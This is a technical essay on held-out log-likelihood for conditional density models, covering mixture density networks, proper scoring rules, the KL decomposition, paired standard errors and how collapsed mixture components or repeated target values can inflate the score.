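# Held-out likelihood as a measure of conditional density models, and where it misleads

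## What a conditional density model predicts and how held-out likelihood scores it

A conditional density model takes some inputs and returns a probability distribution for an unknown quantity, the target. For example, given a galaxy's brightness in several colours, it returns a curve over the galaxy's possible redshifts that is higher where a redshift is more likely. Such models are useful when the spread of possible outcomes matters as well as the best guess, as in astronomy, finance and risk analysis.

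Conditional density models are usually judged by held-out likelihood. The analyst fits the model to part of the data, computes the density it gives to each observed value in the rest, and averages the logarithms of those densities. The score has a sound mathematical basis, but it can mislead. A model can get a very high score by placing a narrow spike of density on a value that recurs in the data, and a single outlier given very low density can outweigh many good predictions.

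### From one number to a distribution

Ordinary regression returns a single number for each input, and the usual way to fit it is least squares, which makes the average squared error as small as possible. Bishop (1994), in *Mixture Density Networks*, worked out what a flexible network learns this way when data are plentiful. Write $f(x)$ for the network's prediction and $y$ for the target. The expected squared error splits into two parts:

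$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-y)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-\mathbb{E}[y\mid x])^2\big] + \mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(y\mid x)\big]$$

Only the first term of the sum depends on $f$. It is zero when $f(x)$ equals the conditional mean, the average target for that input, so the network learns to predict that mean.

That is often a fine answer, but it fails when the target has two likely values with nothing between them. Bishop's example is a robot arm with a shoulder, an elbow, and links of length 0.8 and 0.2. The task is to find joint angles that put the hand at a given point. Many points can be reached with two poses, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. For example, the arm can reach a point about 0.92 from the shoulder with the elbow bent 60 degrees either way. If both poses are equally common in the data, the mean pose has no bend, so the arm points straight at the target and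 the hand lands past it, at distance 1.0.

A conditional density $p(y\mid x)$ avoids this because it describes all the likely values at once. It is a curve over $y$, one curve for each input $x$, and areas under it are probabilities:

$$P(a < y < b \mid x) = \int_a^b p(y\mid x)\,dy$$

The total area under the curve is 1. For the robot arm, the curve has a peak at each pose and is close to zero between them. A user who needs a single number can still compute one, and when there are two peaks, the centre of the more probable peak is usually a better choice than the mean. Duda, Syrek and Gurgul (2019), in *Modelling bid-ask spread conditional distributions using hierarchical correlation reconstruction*, also suggest reporting both peaks as alternatives.

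### Three forms of output

A conditional density model returns a finite list of numbers that specifies a density curve, so it cannot return an arbitrary curve. Models differ in what the numbers mean.

**Mixture density networks.** Bishop's proposal was to build the curve from several bell curves (Gaussians) and let a neural network choose their settings for each input:

$$p(y\mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\,\mathcal{N}\big(y \mid \mu_k(x), \sigma_k(x)^2\big)$$

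Here $K$ is the number of components, and $\pi_k$, $\mu_k$ and $\sigma_k$ are the weight, mean and width of component $k$. For a one-dimensional target, the network has $3K$ outputs. The weights must be positive and sum to 1, so the network computes them with a softmax function, which exponentiates the raw outputs and divides each exponential by their sum. The widths must also be positive. Bishop exponentiates the raw output $a$ for each width, while *Conditional Density Estimation with Neural Networks* (Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues, 2019) uses the softplus function, $\log(1+e^a)$, which grows more slowly.

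Because the weights depend on $x$, the number of peaks can change from one input to the next. Bishop generated 1,000 points from $x = y + 0.3\sin(2\pi y)$ plus a little noise and trained a network with three components to predict $y$ from $x$. At $x = 0.2$ and $x = 0.8$, where only one value of $y$ fits, a single component had nearly all the weight. At $x = 0.5$, where three values fit, the three weights were comparable and the density had three peaks.

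A **conditional normalizing flow** transforms a standard Gaussian into the predicted distribution of $y$, using an invertible function whose parameters depend on $x$. Because the function is invertible, the density at any $y$ can be computed exactly. It equals the Gaussian density at the point that the function maps to $y$, divided by the factor by which the function stretches the axis there (a factor below 1 means it squeezes the axis).

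**Binned distributions.** The third approach cuts the range of the target into bins and predicts a probability for each, as in classification. The best-known current example is TabPFN, a neural network that the company Prior Labs trains in advance on huge numbers of synthetic tables. Given a table of examples and a new row, the network returns a distribution for the missing target without further fitting. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) showed it predicting the striped light pattern of a double-slit experiment, a density with many peaks, from the positions of 1,000 photons. Versions 2 and 3 output probabilities over 5,000 bins, with half of a bell curve attached at each end to cover extreme values, according to *Do Tabular Foundation Models Agree with Themselves?* (Klötergens, Yalavarthi and colleagues, 2026).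 *TabPFN-3.5* (Prior Labs, 2026) describes the newest release, which still predicts a distribution over fixed bins.

A bin probability is not yet a density. To get one, divide by the width of the bin: for $y$ in bin $j$, with probability $P_j$ and width $w_j$,

$$p(y\mid x) = \frac{P_j}{w_j}$$

A bin's probability has to be divided by the bin's width before its logarithm can be compared with a log density. Suppose a bin of width 0.01 has probability 0.02. The density is 2 and its logarithm is 0.69, while the logarithm of the undivided probability is −3.91. The error of 4.6 comes entirely from the bin's width.

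Even researchers who do convert use different methods. Klötergens and colleagues score TabPFN on its exact staircase-shaped density. Izbicki and Rodrigues (2026), in *Benchmarking Tabular Foundation Models for Conditional Density Estimation in Regression*, divide each bin's probability by its width, draw straight lines between bin centres on a grid of 200 points and rescale the result to area 1. *Tabular foundation models for the estimation of probabilistic quasar photometric redshifts* (2026) uses much the same method. In *AutoStan* (2026), a paper on automatic improvement of Bayesian models, the density at $y$ is the probability between $y-0.02$ and $y+0.02$, divided by 0.04. These methods are all defensible, but they smooth the curve by different amounts, so the same forecast can get slightly different scores. The differences should be largest where the curve has sharp features.

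### Training data, test data and the formula

Fitting a mixture density network means adjusting its parameters to give the training targets high density. A flexible network can end up fitting accidents of the training sample, and Rothfuss and colleagues describe this overfitting as severe. The density that a model gives its training data is thus a poor guide to how it will do on new data, so analysts hold out a separate test set. For the robot arm, Bishop drew 1,000 points for training and another 1,000 for testing. Izbicki and Rodrigues hold out 25% of each dataset and average over five random splits, or fifty when only 50 rows are available for training. Duda and colleagues divide the data into ten parts and use each once as the test set. Their scores still varied by about 0.01 between random divisions, so they report only two decimals.

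For a test set of $N$ pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ and a fitted model $\hat p$, the held-out likelihood is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \hat p(y_i \mid x_i)$$

Each term is the log score of one forecast, which is the logarithm of the predicted density at the value that occurred. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. If the rows are independent, the likelihood of the test set is the product of these densities. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum and, as *Statistical Machine Learning for Astronomy* (2025) points out, also avoids underflow. For example, four hundred test points with a density of 0.1 each have a product of $10^{-400}$, which is too small for an ordinary floating-point number to hold.

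The formula is also an average over the empirical distribution, which puts probability $1/N$ on each observed pair. The hope is that the sample is close enough to the unknown true distribution to stand in for it. But a model predicts an entire curve for each row, and when the inputs are continuous, the test set usually contains just one target to compare with that curve. Suppose the test row for the robot arm shows the elbow up. A model that split its density evenly between the two poses scores $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats, lower on that row than a model that put the same peak, at full weight, on the elbow-up pose alone. The advantage of the even split appears only over many rows, and in the long run no forecast has a better average score than the true distribution.

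### Signs, and densities above 1

Many papers reverse the sign, so lower is better, and call the result the negative log-likelihood (NLL) or the negative log predictive density (NLPD). Software for training networks nearly always minimizes the NLL. *Learning Mixture Density via Natural Gradient Expectation Maximization* (Chen, Bayrooti and Morad, 2026) calls it the standard objective for mixture density networks, but proposes replacing it because it converges slowly. On a dataset with outliers, *AutoStan* reports an NLPD of 1.2501 for TabPFN and 1.2256 for its own method. As held-out likelihoods these are −1.2501 and −1.2256, and the gap of 0.0245 nats means that the paper's method gave the observed values a density about 2.5% higher, in the geometric average. Some authors report a sum over the test set instead of a mean (Bishop's error function is a sum), which makes the figure grow with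 the number of rows.

The log-likelihood of a density model can be positive. A density is probability per unit of $y$, so it can exceed 1 as long as the area under the curve equals 1. A uniform forecast over an interval of width 0.1 has height 10, and the logarithm of 10 is about 2.3. A Gaussian has a peak above 1 when its standard deviation is below about 0.4. In Bishop's plot of predicted densities for the three-branch problem, the vertical axis runs up to 20.

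A positive held-out log-likelihood, or equivalently a negative NLL, is therefore not a sign of a mistake, and zero has no special meaning. The score also has no upper limit, because a density curve can be arbitrarily tall if it is narrow enough. This makes the spikes mentioned above possible.

### A worked example

Suppose a test set contains two outcomes, 1 and 3, in metres, and two models each give the same forecast for both. The narrow forecast is a Gaussian with mean 0.8 and width (standard deviation) 0.5. The wide forecast has mean 1 and width 2. The log density of a Gaussian is

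$$\log \mathcal{N}(y\mid\mu,\sigma^2) = -\tfrac12\ln(2\pi) - \ln\sigma - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

For the narrow forecast at $y = 1$ the three terms are −0.92, +0.69 and −0.08, which add up to −0.31. At $y = 3$ the last term becomes −9.68 and the total is −9.91.

| Forecast | Log score at 1 | Log score at 3 | Held-out likelihood | NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow, N(0.8, 0.5²) | −0.31 | −9.91 | −5.11 | 5.11 |
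| Wide, N(1, 2²) | −1.61 | −2.11 | −1.86 | 1.86 |

At the outcome 1, the narrow forecast has a density of 0.74 and the wide forecast 0.20, so the narrow forecast scores 1.3 nats higher. At 3, it scores 7.8 nats lower. That outcome is 4.4 standard deviations from the narrow forecast's centre, and the log density of a Gaussian drops with the square of that distance. The wide forecast's centre is one standard deviation from the same outcome, so its log density there is half a nat below its peak.

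The two models' means differ little in accuracy, with mean squared errors of 2.44 and 2.00. Nearly all of the 3.24-nat difference between their scores comes from the widths of the forecasts. The difference also comes from a single observation. If the test set had contained only the outcome 1, the narrow forecast would have scored higher.

### Why the units matter

If we measure the same outcomes in centimetres, they become 100 and 300, and the narrow forecast becomes a Gaussian with mean 80 and width 50. The forecast is equivalent, but its probability is spread over a hundred times as many units, so every density is a hundredth of what it was and every log score drops by $\ln 100$, about 4.6 nats. The narrow forecast's held-out likelihood goes from −5.11 to −9.71 and the wide forecast's from −1.86 to −6.47, while the gap between them stays at 3.24.

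The same holds for other changes of scale. If a modeller replaces prices by their logarithms, the shift differs from row to row, but it depends only on the observed price, so it is the same for every model. Differences between models therefore stay the same as long as every model is scored on the same rows and in the same units. The absolute score changes with the scale, so a value such as −1.86 means little on its own.

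In practice, standardizing the target can make scores incomparable. Networks train more easily when the target has mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so Rothfuss and colleagues fit their models to normalized data and then transform the density back to the original units. Skipping the last step when the target's standard deviation is 50 raises the score by $\ln 50$, or 3.9 nats, about 160 times the gap between the two methods in *AutoStan*.

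Duda and colleagues predicted bid-ask spreads, the gap between the lowest asking price and the highest bid for a share, for 22 German companies. Before fitting, they replaced each spread with its rank within the company's data, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, so that a forecast that ignores the inputs has a density of about 1 everywhere and scores about 0. Their best result, roughly 1.2 nats, corresponds to a density $e^{1.2} \approx 3.3$ times that of the uninformed forecast. Even on this scale, a lower score for another company doesn't necessarily mean a worse model, because that company's spreads may be harder to predict.

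## The mathematical case for held-out likelihood

A low held-out likelihood can come from a poor model or from a target that is hard to predict. Averaged over new data, the score is exactly the sum of two terms, one for each cause. The term for the target is the same for every model, so the difference between two models' scores depends only on how far each model's densities are from the true ones.

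### Entropy plus divergence

Write $p(y\mid x)$ for the true conditional density and $q(y\mid x)$ for the density from a fitted model. For any single outcome,

$$-\log q(y\mid x) = -\log p(y\mid x) + \log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}$$

Averaging both sides over pairs $(X, Y)$ from the true distribution gives

$$\mathbb{E}[-\log q(Y\mid X)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[-\log p(Y\mid X)]}_{\text{conditional entropy}} + \;\mathbb{E}_X\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid X)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid X)\big)\big]$$

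where, for one input $x$,

$$\mathrm{KL}\big(p(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,q(\cdot\mid x)\big) = \int p(y\mid x)\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}\,dy$$

The left side is the model's expected NLL. The conditional entropy is the expected NLL of the true density, so it does not depend on the model. The last term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log ratio of the true density to the model's, averaged again over inputs.

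Suppose the target is a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every input. Its entropy is 1.42 nats. A Gaussian model with the right mean has an expected NLL of 1.74 if it predicts a standard deviation of 2, and 2.23 if it predicts 0.5. Subtracting the entropy from each gives the KL divergences, 0.32 and 0.81. The difference between the two NLLs, 0.49, is also the difference between the KL divergences, so it can be computed without knowing the entropy.

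The score of 1.74 alone doesn't show how much the model could still improve. Working that out requires the entropy, which depends on the unknown $p$, so the best possible expected score is unknown except in simulations where the researcher wrote down the true density. The shift caused by a change of unit also comes entirely from the entropy, since the KL divergence depends only on the ratio of $p$ to $q$.

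The decomposition also covers models that use different inputs. If one model uses a galaxy's colours and another uses its colours and size, the first is a model of $p(y\mid \text{colours, size})$ that ignores size. Both then have the same entropy term, and any loss from ignoring size is part of the first model's divergence.

### Why no forecast beats the true density

A scoring rule is proper if a forecaster who knows the true distribution cannot improve the expected score by reporting something else, and strictly proper if every other report makes it worse. For the log score this amounts to showing that the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $q = p$. Jensen's inequality is enough. The logarithm is a concave function, so the average of a logarithm is at most the logarithm of the average. For a fixed input,

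$$-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \int_{p>0} p\,\log\frac{q}{p}\,dy \;\le\; \log\int_{p>0} p\,\frac{q}{p}\,dy = \log\int_{p>0} q\,dy \;\le\; \log 1 = 0$$

The first inequality is an equality only if $q/p$ is constant wherever $p$ is positive, because the logarithm is strictly concave. The second is an equality only if all the area under $q$ lies where $p$ is positive. If both are equalities, the constant must be 1, so $q$ equals $p$ except possibly on a set of probability zero.

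The result still holds when the score is averaged over inputs. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) give the general version in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, where a score is strictly proper exactly when predicting the true conditional distribution at almost every input is the only way to reach the best expected score. "Almost every" is defined by the data distribution, so the model's predictions at inputs that never occur don't affect its score.

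Averaging the densities themselves, rather than their logarithms, gives a score that is not proper, as Gneiting and Raftery (2005) show in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*. If the truth is a standard Gaussian, the true density averages 0.28 under this linear score. A forecast that spreads its probability evenly between −0.5 and 0.5 averages 0.38, although 62% of outcomes fall outside that interval. With the logarithm, a single outcome outside the interval makes that forecast's score minus infinity.

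### From the expected score to a test set

The held-out likelihood estimates the expected score from $N$ observed pairs. If those pairs are independent draws from the true distribution and the expected score is finite, the test average converges to the expected score as $N$ grows, by the law of large numbers. This result requires the model to be fixed before the test data come in, so it doesn't apply to the training score.

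Deshpande, Ghosh and colleagues (2024) point out in *Are you using test log-likelihood correctly?* that the law of large numbers requires independent test data but no assumption about the model. The argument therefore also holds for misspecified models, and practically every model is misspecified. With enough test data, the model with the smaller KL divergence from the true distribution will have the higher held-out likelihood, even if both models are far from the truth.

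The forecast with the smallest divergence in its family can still look strange. Among single Gaussians, the one closest to a two-peaked density in KL divergence has that density's mean and variance. For the robot arm, that Gaussian is centred on the straight pose, which never occurs. Held-out likelihood correctly ranks it as the best single Gaussian. A two-component mixture would score far higher, but the comparison shows this only if someone includes such a mixture.

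One might hope to skip all this and compute the KL divergence directly from the test data to the model. It doesn't work. The empirical distribution puts probability $1/N$ on each observed value, while a continuous density gives any single value probability zero, so the ratio inside the logarithm is infinite for every model. Narrow bins show what goes wrong. For simplicity, take a model without inputs and cut the axis into bins of width $h$, so small that each observation has its own bin. The model's probability for a bin is about $h\,q(y_i)$, and the divergence is

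$$\sum_{i=1}^N \frac1N \log\frac{1/N}{h\,q(y_i)} = -\log N - \log h - \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \log q(y_i)$$

As $h$ shrinks, $-\log h$ grows without limit, but by the same amount for every model. Only the last term, the average NLL, depends on the model. An analyst could instead smooth the data into a density and compare the model with that. The result would then depend on the amount of smoothing, and a single target per input is too little data to smooth.

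### How large a difference has to be

The held-out likelihood is an average over the test set, so it varies from one test set to another. If $s$ is the standard deviation of the individual log scores, the standard error of the average is $s/\sqrt{N}$, and an approximate 95% interval is the average plus or minus two standard errors. Deshpande and colleagues cautiously call one model better only if its whole interval lies above the other's.

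That rule throws information away when both models have been scored on the same rows. An outcome that surprises one model usually surprises the other, so their scores rise and fall together. Subtracting row by row removes the shared part. With

$$d_i = \log q_A(y_i\mid x_i) - \log q_B(y_i\mid x_i)$$

the standard error of the difference is $s_d/\sqrt{N}$, where $s_d$ is the standard deviation of the $d_i$. Its square is

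$$s_d^2 = s_A^2 + s_B^2 - 2\,\rho\, s_A s_B$$

and the correlation $\rho$ between the two models' scores is often high.

Suppose each model's log scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 nats, the two models' scores have a correlation of 0.95, and model A is ahead by 0.05 nats on 1,000 rows. Each model's separate interval extends 0.076 nats on either side of its mean, so the two overlap heavily and we can't tell which model is better under the cautious rule. The paired standard error is 0.012 nats, which puts the difference more than four standard errors from zero. With these same spreads, detecting a gap as small as the 0.0245 nats in *AutoStan* would take about 38,000 test rows with separate intervals and about 1,000 with pairing.

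Another advantage of pairing is that replacing prices by their logarithms changes $s_A$ and $s_B$ but not the differences $d_i$ or their standard error.

*Practical Bayesian model evaluation using leave-one-out cross-validation and WAIC* (2015) recommends the paired estimate for this reason. It applies the estimate to an example in which one model leads by 10.2 nats, summed over the data, with a standard error of 5.1. A lead of two standard errors is only suggestive. The paper also warns against using these scores to pick a winner from many models, because the highest score is partly luck.

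*Uncertainty in Bayesian Leave-One-Out Cross-Validation Based Model Comparison* (2020) distinguishes comparing two models fitted to a given dataset from comparing two methods across the datasets they might be applied to. The standard error above covers only the first comparison. A single test set, however large, can't show whether mixture density networks beat normalizing flows on a given kind of problem, because a new training sample would produce different fitted models.

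### Payments and bets

The statistician I. J. Good proposed the log score in a 1951 lecture to the Royal Statistical Society, published as *Rational Decisions* (1952, reprinted 1992), as a way to encourage people to make accurate probability estimates. If forecasters are paid according to the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happened, they maximize their expected payment only by reporting what they actually believe. This property is called strict propriety.

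This reasoning assumes that people maximize expected payment, but people who dislike risk don't. Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, calculated how far such people would misstate their beliefs. The shift was minor in many situations, and the log score was usually the least affected of the three rules.

The score also has a direct meaning in gambling, which Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, traces to Good and later writers. Imagine a bettor who divides all their money among the possible outcomes in proportion to a forecast $q$. A bookmaker sets fair odds from a rival forecast $r$, so that a winning stake on outcome $y$ pays back $1/r(y)$ times the stake. After each round the bettor's money has changed by the factor

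$$\frac{q(y)}{r(y)}, \qquad\text{whose logarithm is}\qquad \log q(y) - \log r(y)$$

The difference between the forecasts' average log scores is therefore the growth rate of the bettor's money. For a continuous target, the bets go on narrow bins, and the bin width cancels from the ratio. Even a lead of 0.0245 nats per round multiplies the stake by nearly twelve over 100 rounds. A bettor who puts nothing on an outcome that then occurs loses everything, which corresponds to a log score of minus infinity.

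Few users of a redshift model or a spread forecast bet this way, with all their wealth at stake each time. Du concedes that such interpretations apply to a specific scenario, and that users who knew their costs and benefits could score forecasts by those instead. The betting argument explains what a nat means, but doesn't show that every user should care about it.

### Bernardo's theorem

Many scores are strictly proper, so propriety alone can't single out the logarithm. A further condition does. A score is local if it depends on the forecast only through the density at the outcome that occurred. José Bernardo proved in 1979 that, for continuous targets and under smoothness conditions, every proper local score has the form

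$$S(q, y) = a\log q(y) + f(y), \qquad a \ge 0$$

The function $f$ doesn't depend on the forecast, so it cancels when forecasts are compared, and $a$ only sets the unit. If the score is strictly proper, $a$ can't be zero. In this sense the log score is essentially the only choice.

The core of the proof is short. Let $s(y, z)$ be the score of a forecast whose density at the outcome $y$ is $z$, and let $s'$ be its derivative with respect to $z$. Suppose a forecaster starts from the true density $p$ and moves a tiny amount of probability from around $y_1$ to around $y_2$. The expected score changes in proportion to

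$$p(y_2)\,s'(y_2, p(y_2)) - p(y_1)\,s'(y_1, p(y_1))$$

Under a proper score the forecaster cannot gain from the move or from its reverse, so the two terms are equal. Since $p$ can be any density, its heights at two points can be any two positive numbers. So $z\,s'(y, z)$ must be the same constant $a$ for every $y$ and $z$. Then $s'(y, z) = a/z$, and integrating over $z$ gives $s(y, z) = a\log z + f(y)$.

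The argument fails when there are only two possible outcomes, because the probability of one fixes the probability of the other. Every score is then local, including the quadratic. With three or more discrete outcomes, the uniqueness result holds, and Bickel credits it to a 1966 paper by Shuford, Albert and Massengill. McCutcheon's *In Favor of Logarithmic Scoring* later showed that their proof doesn't require the score to be differentiable.

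The argument that a proper local score must be logarithmic holds only if "local" means that the score depends on the density's value at the outcome and nothing else. Waghmare and Ziegel describe proper scores that also use the density's slope and curvature there. The best known is the Hyvärinen score, which doesn't change when the density is multiplied by a constant. This makes it useful for fitting certain models whose density has an unknown total area.

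### Should only the outcome count?

Bernardo thought locality was plainly right for scientific reports, because scientists' conclusions should be judged by the probability they gave to a small interval around the true value. Gneiting and Raftery quote this view and call it debatable.

An exam illustrates the case for scoring a forecast only by the probability it gave to what happened. Suppose a question has four possible answers and students spread their probability over them. One student gives 0.50 to the right answer and 0.50 to a single wrong one. Another gives 0.46 to the right answer and 0.18 to each of the others. The quadratic score is twice the probability of the right answer minus the sum of all the squared probabilities, so the first student gets 0.50 and the second gets 0.61. The first student put more on the right answer but gets the lower mark because of how they divided the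 rest. Bickel expects students to find this unfair. He adds that only the log score agrees with Bayesian updating of the weights on competing experts, which uses the probabilities they assigned to what happened.

For densities the reversals can be extreme. The quadratic score of a density, with lower values better, is

$$\int q(z)^2\,dz - 2\,q(y)$$

Du compares two Gaussian forecasts, one centred at −3 with width 0.5 and the other centred at 3 with width 1. If the outcome is −2, the density of the first is about 70,000 times higher there. Yet its quadratic score is 0.35 and the other's is 0.28, where lower is better, so the forecast that gave the outcome almost no density ranks higher. This happens because the narrow forecast has a larger squared area, and its density two standard deviations from its centre is too low to offset that. The quadratic score is still strictly proper when averaged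 over many outcomes, but it can mislead in individual cases and, potentially, on small test sets.

The economist Reinhard Selten argued instead for the quadratic score. His *Axiomatic Characterization of the Quadratic Scoring Rule* (1998) derives it from four properties that he considered desirable. One of them, which Bickel discusses under the name neutrality, is that the expected loss when the truth is $p$ and the forecast is $q$ should be the same as when the truth is $q$ and the forecast is $p$. The KL divergence does not have this property. It is 0.32 nats when the truth has width 1 and the forecast has width 2, but 0.81 nats when the widths are swapped. The quadratic loss, $\int (p-q)^2\,dy$, is 0.066 in both cases.

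Symmetry may not be desirable here, because the truth and the forecast play different roles. A forecast that is too narrow exposes its user to surprises that an overly wide one does not. The quadratic loss also depends on the unit of the target, and Du finds that a smooth change of variable, such as from wind speed to wind power, can reverse the ranking of two forecasts under non-local scores but not under the log score. Still, Selten's objection has merit, because anyone who ranks models by held-out likelihood accepts a heavier penalty for overconfidence than for underconfidence, whether or not that suits the application.

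Another objection comes from weather forecasting, where many people want a score to give credit for near misses. Suppose rainfall can be light, moderate or heavy, and it turns out heavy. A forecast that was certain of moderate rain and one that was certain of light rain both get a log score of minus infinity, although the first was closer. This hardly matters when the forecast is a single smooth bell curve, because a curve centred nearer the outcome usually has more density there. It matters more when forecasts have several narrow peaks, and Gneiting and Raftery consider sensitivity to distance particularly desirable in that case. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which compares cumulative probabilities, is sensitive to distance. Du replies that this sensitivity can mislead too, because a forecast with two separate peaks gets its best CRPS when the outcome lands in the gap between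 them, where the forecast put no probability.

Bickel compared the log and quadratic scores on five years of exam results from 1,030 Stanford students and found a rank correlation of 0.991 between total marks under the two scores. He also reports an older experiment in which 72 people forecast stock prices over ten sessions. The correlation between their average scores under the two rules was lower, at 0.864. Both studies used a handful of discrete answers, where probabilities can't exceed 1. Because densities have no upper limit, we can't assume the two scores would agree as closely on them.

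All strictly proper scores rank the true density first, but Waghmare and Ziegel stress that they can rank imperfect forecasts differently even with infinite data. Du works through the example of the two Gaussians from the start of this section, which have widths of 2 and 0.5 around a truth of width 1. The wide forecast does better under the log and quadratic scores, the narrow one does better under the CRPS, and the two tie under the spherical score, which is also proper.

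### What the argument assumes

The case for held-out likelihood is a proof, and it is as good as its premises. Four of them can fail in practice.

- The target must have a density. If some exact value occurs with positive probability, as when a sensor reports zero or a survey caps incomes, a model can put an ever narrower spike on that value and raise its expected score without limit. There is then no best score for the truth to attain.
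- The expected log score must be finite. If the target's tails are so heavy that its variance is infinite, every Gaussian forecast has an expected score of minus infinity, yet any actual test set will produce an ordinary-looking number. The standard errors need more still, namely a finite variance of the log scores.
- The test data must resemble the data on which people will use the model. The KL divergence in the decomposition is an average over the test inputs, and the targets have to be the quantity of interest, not a noisy or corrupted version of it.
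- KL divergence must be the kind of closeness that the user needs. Deshpande and colleagues construct examples in which the model with the higher held-out likelihood makes worse point predictions, and nothing in the mathematics rules that out.

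## How collapsing components and repeated values break the score

A mixture density network can raise its training likelihood without limit by narrowing one component to a spike on a single data point. Such a spike usually has almost no effect on the held-out likelihood, because a new continuous target almost never falls on it. But if the same exact value appears in both the training and test sets, a spike on that value can raise the held-out likelihood without limit too.

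### Why the training likelihood has no upper limit

Take training targets $y_1, \dots, y_N$, ignore the inputs for now, and consider a mixture of two Gaussians. Centre the first on $y_1$ with weight $\pi$ and width $s$, and give the second a fixed mean $\mu$ and width $\sigma$:

$$q(y) = \pi\,\mathcal{N}(y\mid y_1, s^2) + (1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(y\mid\mu,\sigma^2)$$

At $y_1$ the first component alone has density $\pi/(s\sqrt{2\pi_0})$, where $\pi_0 = 3.14\ldots$ is the circle constant. At every other point the second component supplies some density that doesn't depend on $s$. So

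$$\sum_{i=1}^N \log q(y_i) \;\ge\; \log\pi - \log s - 0.92 + \sum_{i=2}^N \log\big[(1-\pi)\,\mathcal{N}(y_i\mid\mu,\sigma^2)\big]$$

As the width $s$ shrinks towards zero, $-\log s$ grows without limit and the other terms on the right-hand side don't change. Each tenfold reduction in $s$ adds 2.3 nats to the total.

The second component is necessary because if a single Gaussian shrinks around $y_1$, the log density at a distance $d$ from $y_1$ falls like $-d^2/(2s^2)$, much faster than $-\log s$ rises.

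*A data driven equivariant approach to constrained Gaussian mixture modeling* (Rocci, Gattone and Di Mari, 2016) traces this result to Kiefer and Wolfowitz in 1956 and Day in 1969. It causes trouble for the EM algorithm, the standard way to fit mixtures. EM alternates between computing each component's share of every data point and refitting the components to those shares. Once the parameters are close to a collapsed solution, EM moves towards it extremely fast. A component left with a single point gets weight $1/N$ and variance zero.

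A component can also settle on a handful of points that happen to lie close together, which gives a high but finite likelihood and badly biased estimates. Rocci and colleagues note that such a component usually has a small weight and a small variance. Maximum likelihood can still work, because Kiefer proved in 1978 that one of the local maxima converges to the true parameter values as the data grow. But the analyst has to find that maximum, and can't do so by picking the highest one.

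In a mixture density network the widths depend on the input, so even a single component can collapse onto a training point. A flexible network can pass its mean through $(x_1, y_1)$ and shrink the width only for inputs very near $x_1$, which leaves the density at the other training points intact. Rothfuss, Ferreira and colleagues (2019), in *Noise Regularization for Conditional Density Estimation*, fitted a mixture density network to 3,000 samples from a conditional Gaussian by plain maximum likelihood. The fitted density was full of spikes, although the true density had one smooth peak at each input.

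### Deep latent variable models

Mattei and Frellsen (2018), in *Leveraging the Exact Likelihood of Deep Latent Variable Models*, proved that a model is no safer when a single network generates all its components. A deep latent variable model draws a hidden vector $z$ from a simple distribution, and a neural network called the decoder turns $z$ into the mean and covariance of a Gaussian for the data. Averaging over $z$ gives a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians. Variational autoencoders are the best-known way to train such a model.

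The proof gives an explicit decoder. Its mean equals one training point $x_i$ for every $z$, and its variance in every direction is

$$\exp\big(\alpha\tanh(\alpha\, w\cdot z) - \alpha\big)$$

for some fixed vector $w$ and a large number $\alpha$. Where $w\cdot z$ is positive, the hyperbolic tangent is close to 1 and the variance is close to 1. Where it is negative, the variance is close to $e^{-2\alpha}$, which is practically zero. The infinite mixture therefore behaves like the two-component mixture above, with a spike on $x_i$ and a broad Gaussian that keeps the other points' densities away from zero. A decoder with one hidden unit can do this. Giving the decoder extra inputs, to make the model conditional, doesn't help, since the decoder can ignore them.

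The models in this sequence are useless because each has a single peak, at $x_i$, and no correlation between variables. Mattei and Frellsen also checked whether the problem arises in ordinary training, using the Frey faces, a set of small photographs of one man's face. The training objective of an unconstrained model, which is a lower bound on its likelihood, appeared to grow without limit while the model got worse on new images. The problem can't occur with binary outputs, because the model then assigns probabilities, which can't exceed 1.

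### A spike on a continuous target

Suppose the target is continuous and training has left a component of weight 0.01 with a width of $10^{-6}$ around one training value. If the true density there is 0.4, a test target has about four chances in a million of falling within five widths of the spike, so this probably won't happen in 1,000 test rows.

Each row then loses only the 1% of probability in the spike, which lowers its log score by $-\ln 0.99 \approx 0.01$ nats, provided that the other components cover the region where the collapsed one used to be. In the earlier example of paired scores, the row-by-row differences had a standard deviation of 0.38 nats, so a gap of 0.01 nats would reach two standard errors only at about 5,800 test rows. A component that EM has collapsed onto one of 1,000 training points would have weight 0.001 and lower the score by a tenth as much.

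I wouldn't count this against the score, because 1% of the probability is in the wrong place and the penalty is about right for that. When a network puts narrow spikes of density around many training points, most test targets fall between the spikes and the held-out likelihood drops sharply.

### A spike on a repeated value

Now suppose 5% of the targets share one exact value, such as zero. A smooth model scores −1 on average, both on the repeated value and on the rest. Add a component of weight 0.05 and width $s$ at that value, and scale the rest of the density by 0.95. The log density at the repeated value becomes about

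$$\ln 0.05 - \ln s - 0.92 = -\ln s - 3.91$$

and the other 95% of rows each lose $-\ln 0.95 \approx 0.05$ nats.

| Width of the spike | Log score at the repeated value | Held-out likelihood | Gain per test point |
|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | −1 | −1 | – |
| 0.001 | 2.99 | −0.85 | 0.15 |
| One millionth | 9.90 | −0.50 | 0.50 |
| One billionth | 16.81 | −0.16 | 0.84 |

Every further factor of 1,000 adds 0.35 nats, and the only limit is the computer's numerical precision. More test data won't help, because the repeated value makes up 5% of a large test set too.

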